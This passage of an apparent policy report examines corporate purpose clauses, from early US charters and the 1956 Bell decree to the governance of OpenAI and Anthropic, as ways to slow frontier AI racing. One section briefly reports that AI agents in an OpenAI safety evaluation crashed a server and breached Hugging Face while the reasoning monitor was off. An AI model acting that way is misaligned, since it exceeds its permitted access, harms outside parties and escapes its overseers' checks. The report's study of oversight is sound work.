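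The NPT did not restrain the race between the United States and the Soviet Union. The world had somewhat under 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty took effect in 1970 and more than 60,000 by the mid-1980s, nearly all of them American or Soviet. The two superpowers eventually limited their arsenals through separate agreements on the number of launchers, missiles and warheads. A similar treaty for AI could keep other countries away from the frontier while American and Chinese developers kept racing. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, removing teams that are far behind does not widen the gap between the first two.

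Emery-Xu and colleagues also revive the idea of an international monopoly, in which a single organisation builds the most advanced systems. The American report of 1946 proposed something similar for nuclear energy, with an international authority in charge of all the dangerous stages of production, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on terms. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than a ban that every state had to observe separately, though members might have to give up some sovereignty. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to say whether a monopoly, a non-proliferation treaty or inspected limits on development would be most feasible.

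## Case histories: companies confined by charter or court order

A government can restrict a corporation without negotiating a treaty, because the corporation exists only with a government's approval. In the early United States, a corporation could lawfully do little beyond what its charter named, so every incorporated business was subject to something like a purpose mandate.

### Charters for a stated purpose

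In the early United States, anyone who wanted to form a corporation had to ask a state legislature for a special act. These acts usually listed a narrow set of purposes, according to Pollman's *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause*. Most business corporations chartered before 1800 built or ran canals, turnpikes, bridges and other public works. In return, legislatures often gave them a monopoly, the right to set tolls or the power to take land.

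Courts could hold a company to its purpose. Under the doctrine of ultra vires (Latin for "beyond the powers"), an act outside the charter was void, or shareholders could have it set aside. If a bridge company bought a cotton mill, a judge could undo the purchase. The state could also bring a quo warranto suit, asking a court to revoke the charter of a company that had abused or neglected its purpose.

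Many early shareholders wanted the clause enforced. They were local merchants and farmers who used the canal or the bank, and they didn't want it to come under a competitor's control. Later shareholders mostly wanted a profit, and a narrow purpose made it harder for the company to move into a better business. Judges also grew uneasy about the doctrine. Cox and Hazen, in *The Scope Of The Authorized Business And Duties To Other Constituencies*, write that voiding acts outside a company's stated purpose caused serious unfairness, and that courts came to read corporate powers broadly. The unfairness could fall, for instance, on a supplier whose contract with a company turned out to be worthless because of a clause it had never read.

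Legislatures gave up special charters mainly because politicians were handing them to allies. General incorporation laws let anyone form a company on standard terms. Connecticut's law of 1837 covered manufacturing, mining and "any other lawful business". By 1875 such laws usually allowed any lawful business except a few kinds, such as banks and railroads. Some states still required each company to keep to its declared business. Wyoming's constitution of 1889 allowed a corporation only one general line of business.

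A powerful company could get round even a narrow charter. The Pennsylvania Railroad had permission to run trains only within Pennsylvania. It persuaded the legislature to charter a second company for general business purposes, then used that company to buy railways in other states.

### Standard Oil and the New Jersey laws

State governments began using the old doctrine against monopolies as they spread in the 1880s. *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations in the Gilded Age* (Lamoreaux, 2023) explains that a corporation could not buy shares in other corporations unless the law allowed it. In *People v. Chicago Gas Trust* (1889), the Illinois Supreme Court dissolved a company formed to buy control of Chicago's gas suppliers. The founders had written share buying into the company's charter, but the court ruled that this was not a lawful purpose.

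Standard Oil, an Ohio corporation, faced the same obstacle. Its lawyers therefore arranged for shareholders of the refineries it took over to transfer their shares to a board of trustees dominated by Standard's officers. By the early 1880s this trust controlled about 90% of the country's refiners.

State attorneys general brought quo warranto suits against the trusts and usually won. They only had to show that a company had exceeded its charter, not that it had harmed competition. A purpose mandate would likewise let an AI regulator act against a model without first proving it dangerous.

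Winning in court did not always change a company's conduct much. In *State v. Standard Oil* (1892), the Ohio Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil to leave the trust but did not dissolve the company, and Standard evaded the order.

New Jersey had already given the trusts a legal alternative. Its corporation law of 1875 was looser than its neighbours' laws. In 1888 it allowed corporations to own shares in one another and made mergers easier, and in 1896 it passed a full new corporation law. According to Grandy's *New Jersey Corporate Chartermongering, 1875–1929* (1989), the state did this in exchange for incorporation fees and franchise taxes. Most of the trusts gradually reorganised as New Jersey corporations. Standard did so in 1899 and could then do what had been unlawful for it in Ohio, as any New Jersey corporation could.

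Delaware soon copied New Jersey. Its constitution of 1897 replaced special charters with general incorporation, and its general corporation law followed in 1899. It also charged lower franchise taxes, according to a review on the legal site Jotwell. New Jersey passed strict antitrust laws in 1913 but quickly backtracked for fear of losing fees to Delaware. In the study under review, Sarath Sanga finds that New Jersey's share of new charters had been falling since about 1903, because other states had copied its law. Records from those years are patchy, so the date is uncertain.

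Open-ended purpose clauses were already common a decade before New Jersey's law of 1888, so they did not originate in competition between states. That competition let companies own their competitors, one of the last purposes the law still denied them. Delaware's law now lets people form a corporation for "any lawful business or purposes". Under this wording, directors still may not break the law for profit. But apart from public benefit corporations, which choose a narrower purpose (Section 9), few American companies have a clause that would stop them from changing their line of business.

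### Purpose clauses when companies can choose their state

Lamoreaux disputes many historians' description of this episode as a race to the bottom, in which states weakened their laws to attract companies. She argues that only small states could earn enough from charters to make the competition worthwhile, and that most others were slow to follow. By 1903, 13 states had made mergers easier and six let corporations own shares in other companies, while 21 still regulated how much a corporation could borrow.

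States could also control companies incorporated elsewhere. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1869 that a state could exclude another state's corporations or admit them on its own terms. In 1894, for example, Massachusetts barred outside corporations from any kind of business that it denied to its own.

A purpose clause in a charter thus binds only the companies that choose that charter, whereas a condition on doing business binds every company that wants to sell in the state. An AI developer can change its legal home with some paperwork and a shareholder vote, but moving its data centres would take years. A legislature that wanted to restrain training would therefore do better to regulate the data centres on its territory, or sales to its residents, than the purposes in company charters.

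Control over sales also has limits. Texas could bar Standard Oil from doing business in the state but could not stop it from refining oil in New Jersey. If a state barred non-ecological models from its market, developers would earn less from them but could keep training them elsewhere.

Lamoreaux also found that states where big companies had invested most were the most likely to give up prosecuting the trusts. Enforcement lasted longer in the West, where farmers' organisations were strong and few trusts had their headquarters. If AI follows the same pattern, the governments with the most data centres on their territory will be the least willing to enforce a purpose mandate, even though they will be the best able to do so.

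### The 1956 decree against Bell

A court can confine a single company by order without other states' agreement. The best-studied example is the 1956 consent decree (a court-enforced settlement) against the Bell System, the group of companies that American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T) controlled. Bell owned or controlled 85% of US local telephone facilities and 98% of long-distance ones. It bought its equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. Its research company, Bell Labs, invented the transistor in 1947 and in 1950 employed about 1% of American scientists and engineers.

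The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against the breakup. The Attorney General then invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would cause it "no real injury", and in 1954 AT&T offered to license its patents.

The final decree had two main parts. Bell had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents, 1.3% of all American patents then in force, without charging royalties. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications, where regulators controlled what it could earn. Bell kept Western Electric, and a congressional committee later called the decree "devoid of merit".

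In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) counted citations to the patents as a sign of follow-on work, since an inventor who builds on an earlier patent is supposed to cite it. They matched 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit began with 70,180 patents from other owners. Matched patents came from the same year and field of technology and had the same number of citations up to 1949.

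From 1949 to 1954, other companies cited the two groups of patents at almost the same rate. The Bell patents pulled ahead in 1955, when the terms of the settlement were becoming known, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. In that period, a Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year from other companies, 17% more than the 0.115 or so it would have received without the decree.

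The table shows who was responsible. The figures for Bell's own inventors, former Bell inventors and unconnected inventors are calculated from the paper's estimates.

| Inventors citing the Bell patents | Change in citations, 1955–60 |
|---|---|
| Everyone outside Bell | +17% |
| Young, small companies and individuals | +32% |
| Older or larger companies | +6%, could be chance |
| Inventors with no connection to Bell | +25% |
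| Former Bell inventors and their co-inventors | −36% |
| Bell itself | −32% |

Four large companies, including General Electric, already had patent-sharing agreements with Bell and gained nothing from the decree. Their citations of Bell's patents showed no clear change, which makes it less likely that Bell's fields were simply becoming more popular. But citations are an imperfect measure, because patent examiners add some of them and an inventor may cite a patent without having needed it.

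Almost none of the extra citations came from telecommunications, although 42% of the patents were mainly useful there. Bell's local telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made. A competitor could use Bell's designs for free but had almost nobody to sell to. The published article (Watzinger et al., 2020), which has the same title, also reports a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

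The evidence for a lasting effect comes from counting all new patents instead of citations. In narrow fields where Bell held at least one of the licensed patents, other companies applied for about 25% more patents by 1960 than they would have otherwise, and the gap kept growing after Bell's patents expired. But this increase began in 1953, before anyone knew the terms of the decree, so the decree can't explain all of it. Watzinger and colleagues point out that Bell had just begun to license the transistor.

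### Did the limit on Bell's business change its research?

The free licences can explain why outsiders cited Bell's patents more, but the effect of the business limit shows mainly in what Bell did afterwards. Bell did not cut its research. The staff of Bell Labs grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960 and 15,000 in 1965, and AT&T kept spending about the same share of its revenue on research. Bell patented only slightly less than it would have if it had kept pace with other companies in the same fields.

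Bell's research did change direction, with a growing share of its new patents concerning telecommunications, the only business it was still allowed to be in. The limit seems a likely cause, since Bell could no longer build a business on a discovery in another field. This evidence is weaker than the citation results, however, because there was no similar company without a decree to compare Bell with. Losing control of its patents may also have pushed Bell back towards its main business. Watzinger and colleagues cite findings that large companies tend to move their research elsewhere when a court strikes down one of their patents outside their core fields.

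The business limit may have made the licences more effective. A small company that built a product on a Bell patent knew Bell would never enter its market. Because both parts of the decree took effect together, the citation counts can't show how much this assurance helped.

Bell's research budget held up partly because regulators set Bell's prices to give it a fair return on its costs, so it had little reason to cut research. A frontier AI developer has no such protection. If a court confined it to ecological work, its investors might leave and its research might shrink, which would slow it more than the decree slowed Bell.

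### The transistor

Bell began to license the transistor on standard terms in 1952, four years before the decree, so the transistor gives some idea of how much each part of the decree mattered. With the lawsuit pending, Bell's managers were reluctant to draw attention to the company's power by charging high prices. In April 1952 they invited more than 100 people from 40 companies to a nine-day symposium, which included a visit to the transistor factory. Thirty companies then each paid a $25,000 advance on royalties.

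Citations to the transistor patents began to rise in 1953 and ended up about 52% higher than expected. They did not jump again in 1956, when the royalties fell to zero and Bell lost the right to enter other industries. Open access to the technology therefore seems to have mattered much more than the price or the limit on Bell's business. The estimate is rough because it rests on about 200 patents and no ordinary patent is a good match for the transistor.

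People also carried knowledge out of Bell. Gordon Teal, who had improved the transistor there, joined Texas Instruments, then a small company. William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, left to start a semiconductor company in Palo Alto. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, credited the lawsuit and Bell's liberal licensing with getting the independent semiconductor industry started. But the statistics don't suggest that departing staff caused the general rise in citations, since former Bell inventors cited the patents less after the decree.

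### Unix

Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs researchers began to write in 1969, illustrates the business limit better because the free licences covered only patents from before the decree and so did not affect it. AT&T could not enter the computer business, and from the 1970s it licensed Unix to universities for a small fee, with the source code but without support. Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote and distributed their own improved version.

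The settlement that broke up the Bell System in the early 1980s also released AT&T from the limit on its business. AT&T then began selling Unix as a commercial product, and in 1992 a subsidiary sued over software derived from the Berkeley version. This change suggests that the limit had been one reason AT&T shared Unix so generously before, though Bell's researchers also liked to share their work with universities.

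Unix also shows that a limit on a company's business may barely restrict its research. Bell Labs could write an operating system because a telephone company needs computers. A developer confined to ecological services could defend building a general-purpose model in the same way, as the lawyers in Section 1 did.

### If a court confined a leading AI developer

Suppose a court ordered the leading AI developer to work only toward ecological goals and to license its methods to everyone else. Bell's history suggests that the developer would do more ecological research, while young companies would take its techniques into finance, office software and every other field it had left. In Armstrong and colleagues' model (Section 2), this would narrow the leader's advantage and make corner-cutting more likely.

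Without compulsory licensing, the effect would probably be smaller. AI developers keep much of their knowledge secret, whereas Bell's patents were already public and its competitors needed only permission to use them. However, the confined developer's engineers would still be free to leave, and several frontier competitors are ready to hire them. In the early 1950s, the semiconductor industry was just getting started.

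## What the charters of AI companies have and have not restrained

Most American companies may now pursue any lawful business, but OpenAI and Anthropic chose to write a public purpose into their founding documents. These clauses are the closest any frontier developer has come to operating under a purpose mandate. Both companies have since faced decisions in which their public purpose conflicted with racing for frontier capability.

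### What the clauses forbid

OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Its 2018 Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the Charter, OpenAI can also fulfill the mission by helping others build AGI that benefits everyone, so the mission doesn't oblige OpenAI to build AGI itself. The mission does forbid AGI that benefits only a few people. But nobody can check whether a system will meet that condition when its training run begins, because the benefits depend on what happens years later.

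Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Development is itself the purpose. A pause could count as responsible, but a company that permanently gave up advanced AI would struggle to argue that it was still fulfilling this purpose. The clause forbids irresponsible development but lets the directors decide what counts as irresponsible.

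Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) divides the company's purpose into five aims: solving the technical problems of AI safety, making safe practice universal and legally enforced, strengthening democracy, expanding prosperity and sharing the benefits widely. Under the third aim, democracies would "hold the lead in AI". On that reading, outpacing Chinese developers is part of the public benefit, and a director who voted to speed up development could cite the purpose clause in support.

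OpenAI has also reworded its mission statement several times. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) notes that the word "safely" has disappeared. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the versions in OpenAI's tax filings and finds that the company cut nearly everything in 2024 except the sentence about benefiting humanity. But a tax filing only describes a charity's mission. The binding text is in the certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI agreed in 2025 to carry that text over unchanged.

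### Who can enforce a company's purpose

Both companies are now public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance profit against the stated purpose. ProMarket (2024) asked who would enforce the social purposes of AI companies. In this kind of corporation, only shareholders can, and directors owe no duty to the public that is supposed to benefit.

A shareholder who wants to sue over how the directors strike the balance needs at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Before Anthropic listed its shares, a 2% stake would have been worth about $28 billion at the later offering price. Now about 24,000 shares are enough. But a judge will uphold the directors' decision if they were well informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve. If a shareholder accused Anthropic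 of racing, the directors could probably defend themselves successfully by arguing that humanity benefits when a careful company stays ahead of careless ones.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes that the corporate form permits directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them "directly accountable to other stakeholders".

A charity has no shareholders, so the state supervises it. In California, the attorney general has primary responsibility for holding charities to their stated purposes, and can go to court without owning a stake or having lost money. Members of the public usually can't sue a charity over its purpose, but its directors still can't abandon that purpose and divide the assets among themselves or their investors.

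A benefit corporation can abandon its purpose much more easily. Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, partly out of concern for safety, according to Fan and Nguyen, who compare the structures of AI companies. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024 without announcing it. At the time, Musk was accusing OpenAI of betraying its public mission. The change required a shareholder vote but no regulator's consent. Giving up the status probably made little difference to the race, because xAI had released its first chatbot within months of its founding, while it was still a benefit corporation.

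### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

One passage in OpenAI's Charter would restrain a race directly. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In its comparison of AI companies' structures, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, described this "assist clause" as a way to avoid racing in the last stages before AGI.

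In the model of Armstrong and colleagues (Section 2), such a promise could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, with an enmity of 0.5. The leader is 0.1 ahead and the risk of disaster is 80%. If the second team stops competing, the lead grows to 0.4 and the risk falls to 20%, even before the second team helps the leader. Few of the mandates in Section 2 reduce the risk as much, because most of them leave the leader's closest rival in the race.

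But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is close and safety-conscious enough. While OpenAI believes it is ahead, the trigger cannot apply. If it falls behind, it has a strong commercial reason to find fault with the leader's values. The Charter also contains an opposing commitment, that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

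In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that do not mention its Charter's promise to step aside (Euronews, 2026). The promise has not lapsed, because OpenAI has agreed with California to keep publishing the Charter as the description of how it will carry out its mission. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, asked the company to confirm the promise and explain what it had done to prepare to keep it.

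### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI's purpose had stronger legal backing during the first serious conflict than it has now. A nonprofit board with no duty to investors controlled the whole company, and investors' profits were capped. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not having been "consistently candid" with it.

Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. In an open letter, they complained that directors had told managers it "would be consistent with the mission" to let the company be destroyed. The directors' position was legally defensible, because a charity set up to benefit humanity may close a business that no longer serves that purpose. Altman returned within four days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left.

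The episode is a poor test of whether a purpose clause can slow development. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review found the dismissal was caused by a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety. The episode does test whether a board with full legal control can overrule a company's staff. The board couldn't, because the staff could have moved to another developer within days and many held shares they expected to sell soon.

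*Developments in the Law*, a survey of AI law in the *Harvard Law Review*, similarly argues that although AI companies designed their structures to weaken shareholders, the greater threat to a private AI company's mission may come from others in the technology industry. Toner and McCauley (2024), two of the directors who lost their seats, concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called for regulation. They have an obvious interest in blaming the system rather than their own handling of the dismissal, but the speed of their defeat supports their conclusion.

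### The attorneys general's conditions

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's control, arguing that it needed to attract more investment. Outside groups objected, as did the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. In October the business became a public benefit corporation and no longer capped investors' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove every director.

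Charity law thus preserved the nonprofit's control, at least formally. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the concessions followed an investigation of a year and a half. The attorneys general had unusual leverage because OpenAI wanted their assurance that they would not try to block the deal. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI promised in return, including the following:

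- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not investors' profits.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk tests.
- The company must report publicly every year on its progress towards the mission.
- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission or give up control.
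- A court in San Francisco decides disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

The rule on safety decisions is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation because it doesn't allow profit to be considered at all. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the safety committee.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions. He reported no pushback from OpenAI. His testimony is the clearest evidence that a body with a duty only to the mission has slowed a frontier developer. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders cannot estimate the effect on the race.

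The committee's effect on capability was probably modest. It may review how OpenAI develops and releases models, but the agreement spells out only a power to halt releases. A developer that holds back a finished model loses some revenue, but its engineers can still use the model to help build the next one. Blocking training runs would affect capability much more directly.

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 (Section 3) raised doubts about how closely anyone was applying the mission-only rule. Not For Private Gain notes that on 27 June OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to a safety evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed its evaluations three days later. The software that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble wasn't running on those tests. Outsiders don't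 know whether anyone told the safety committee about any of this before the breach.

OpenAI then paused some training and evaluation of its next model, Astra, whose hacking ability was approaching the level the company treats as critical. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The company cited the breach and its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy on dangerous capabilities. It could have taken both steps under any charter. The framework also leaves release decisions to the chief executive or a designee, unless the committee intervenes.

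The committee's independence is limited in practice. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. The Delaware Department of Justice required the nonprofit to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board within a year (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). OpenAI met the deadline in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors sit on both boards, and *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, calls this the bare minimum. The nonprofit's shares are worth close to $200 billion, so holding OpenAI back would also reduce the nonprofit's wealth.

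### Musk's case and the question it left open

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued it in 2024. He claimed the company had broken its founding promise to develop AI for the public rather than for private gain. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026, and in May the jury found Musk had brought his claims too late. The jury therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, or what the mission forbade.

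Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for anyone trying to enforce a company's legal purpose, because the company can depart from it gradually. OpenAI moved away from its original form in steps. It created a capped-profit business in 2019, took money from Microsoft, published less of its research and then removed the cap. A plaintiff who sues at the first step may not yet be able to show harm, but may miss the deadline by waiting until the harm is obvious.

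Musk also owned a competing developer that stood to gain if a court held OpenAI back. Rivals have the money to bring such cases and a reason to watch each other closely, so they might be useful enforcers of a purpose mandate that binds the whole industry. But a win for Musk would have restrained only OpenAI. The trial did at least produce Kolter's testimony about the delays, which the public might otherwise not have heard.

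### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general supervises its purpose as California's does OpenAI's. It instead created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose directors through a special class of shares. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this arrangement as the company's main innovation on the ordinary benefit corporation.

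Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trust chooses three of the seven directors by itself and shareholders elect three. The trust also nominates the remaining director, who may have the deciding vote, but it can neither appoint nor remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. The report by Stokel-Walker and others that the trust can appoint and remove four directors is true only with that qualification.

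Anthropic's seven co-founders also jointly own a single share that carries 50.1% of shareholder votes on most matters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Together they own only about a tenth of the company, and they have pledged to give most of that away. The special share lapses if the group that holds it includes fewer than three of them for 90 days.

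Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock market filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Governance Intelligence summarises a research paper that found investors keep a way to override the directors who are supposed to protect the mission. This power protects investors from a reckless board, but it weakens the directors most likely to insist on safety. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement as of early October 2026, so outsiders couldn't tell exactly how someone might dissolve the trust.

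The trust has never publicly opposed management. One of its four seats on the board was empty for months after a director resigned in May 2026, and the chief executive could break any resulting tie. The trustees in October were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They are well qualified to judge a company's conduct in general, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a good-governance body than an AI safety one.

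Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and its existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $94 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). New shareholders have little formal power because of the founders' votes, but they can still sell their shares, and a falling share price makes it harder for the company to raise money and to pay staff in stock. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power, some 24 times its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A company with such contracts has to keep growing quickly to pay for them, whatever its charter permits.

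### The abandoned pause promise and the training delay

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy contained a more specific restraint than its charter. The company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped this unilateral commitment, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on.

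Anthropic's purpose clause didn't prevent it from withdrawing the promise. The company could present both the promise and its withdrawal as responsible development, and no shareholder sued the directors over the withdrawal. The promise was in a voluntary policy, which is easier to amend than a charter. If Anthropic had written it into its certificate of incorporation, removing it would have required at least a shareholder vote and a public filing.

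Nine months later, the company did slow down alone. On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

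Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think their model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. Some readers of StanislavKrym's post on the delay were more suspicious, and one asked whether Anthropic had just finished training one generation of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway.

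Another of Anthropic's steps may matter more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

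It's hard to credit the charter with the training delay. The same clause was in force in February, when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and in November, when it paused, so it alone can't explain either decision. The clause may have made the delay easier to defend, because directors of a benefit corporation can put safety before profit without much fear of a lawsuit. But directors of ordinary companies also have wide freedom to postpone a product, especially for security reasons. The founders' votes and Amodei's views are more likely causes, and both could change without any change to the charter.

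### Comparing three companies

In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google DeepMind. All three promise to benefit humanity, but DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit company. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's special structures restrained them, the two companies should behave differently from DeepMind.

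| Company | Legal form | Who chooses the directors | Who can enforce the public purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Benefit corporation under a nonprofit | The nonprofit | The nonprofit, the attorneys general and large shareholders |
| Anthropic | Benefit corporation with a trust | The trust and the founders | Shareholders with enough stock |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary company | Alphabet's shareholders choose the parent's board | Nobody |
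| xAI | Benefit corporation until 2024, then an ordinary company | Its owners | Nobody since 2024 |

Lévesque concludes that all three companies ultimately resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests. Training and running frontier models costs so much that each company has to satisfy whoever pays for it. In *Coming Soon*, an announcement of the report, Lévesque (2026) adds that stock market listings will weaken the mission further but also give activists new tools, such as shareholder campaigns and securities disclosure rules.

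The comparison is good evidence that a special structure isn't enough to keep a company out of the race, since two of the three leading companies have one. It's weaker evidence that structure makes no difference. With only three companies, any difference in conduct could come from their size, age, leaders or customers. DeepMind, for instance, can draw on Alphabet's advertising profits, so it might behave better or worse than an independent company with the same legal form.

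Founders also choose their company's structure, and those who worry about safety are more likely to choose a restrictive one. If Anthropic turned out to be the most careful of the three, its founders' beliefs might explain both its caution and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. No one can observe what OpenAI would have done without its safety committee. Kolter's delays may be small exceptions to Lévesque's conclusion, or management may have been inclined to wait anyway when the committee requested them.

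A second comparison is within OpenAI's own history, as it changed from a pure nonprofit to a capped-profit business and then a benefit corporation. It raced harder as its structure loosened. But it also grew and faced stronger rivals over the same years, and it loosened the structure to raise money for the race. The need for capital may therefore have caused both the faster pace and the weaker charter.

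A more useful study would compare specific decisions in which putting safety first meant giving something up. It would record what each board knew, who argued for delay and whether anyone cited the purpose clause. Companies rarely publish such records, but outside evaluators or a court could obtain them.

### Does a public mission require staying at the frontier?

OpenAI's Charter and Amodei give similar reasons why a company with a public mission should build the most capable models. A developer at the frontier can study the newest dangers, show that safeguards work and have a say when governments write rules, while one that stops leaves all of this to competitors.

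Amodei calls the hoped-for effect a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Amodei writes that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies usually become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. Amodei admits to a "real tension", since a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the whole field. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it believed that no one could build AI safely, but otherwise considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable.

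A reader of StanislavKrym's post illustrated the logic with numbers. Suppose Anthropic thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then be a bad bet, even though a 20% chance of disaster is terrible. But each competitor can make the same calculation in its own favour. If OpenAI and Google also give themselves 80% and everyone else 60%, all three go on racing, and at most one of them can be right. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that agreeing to slow down would raise the chance of a good outcome above 80%.

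Critics therefore see the argument as a licence to race, because a public mission can justify almost any speed as long as some competitor looks less careful. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve its own successors, and a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will go well if everyone does their job. Lifland would rather the United States paused AI research as soon as possible, used the time to negotiate with China, and resumed slowly only if the talks failed.

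Formal models partly support both sides. In Gan's model, a catastrophe becomes noticeably less likely even if only one laboratory slows down. But the model assumes that all laboratories are equally careful, while Amodei's case depends on Anthropic being more careful than the rest. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a firm that credibly commits to caution leads others to slow down, which is close to a race to the top. That result depends on the commitment being credible, and Anthropic withdrew its most specific commitment in February.

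A charter could make the argument easier to test by stating in advance what would count against it. It might require the company to stop if rivals failed to adopt its safety practices within two years, or if an outside evaluator found that the company's lead was speeding up the field. Anthropic's clause contains nothing of this kind. OpenAI's promise to step aside comes closest, but OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions have been met.

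Some evidence supports the argument. Anthropic was the first to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and the White House accord then recommended similar steps to the whole industry. Anthropic has also turned down business over military uses of its models (Section 10). But these examples concern safeguards and customers, and nobody has yet shown that a leading company's good example made its rivals train more slowly.

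### Two lawsuits over the pace of development

People outside the companies can't enforce either charter, so a group of nonprofits has sued under California's law against unfair business practices instead. According to Claims Journal, Public Citizen and others filed the suit in San Francisco in November 2026 against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the AI division of SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite as evidence warnings from several of the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

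The nonprofits must first show that they lost money or property, as this law requires of private plaintiffs. They must then persuade a judge that training a model is an unfair practice even though it has not yet harmed anyone. If they won, the order would bind five American developers at once, which no company's charter can do, but it would not bind any Chinese developer.

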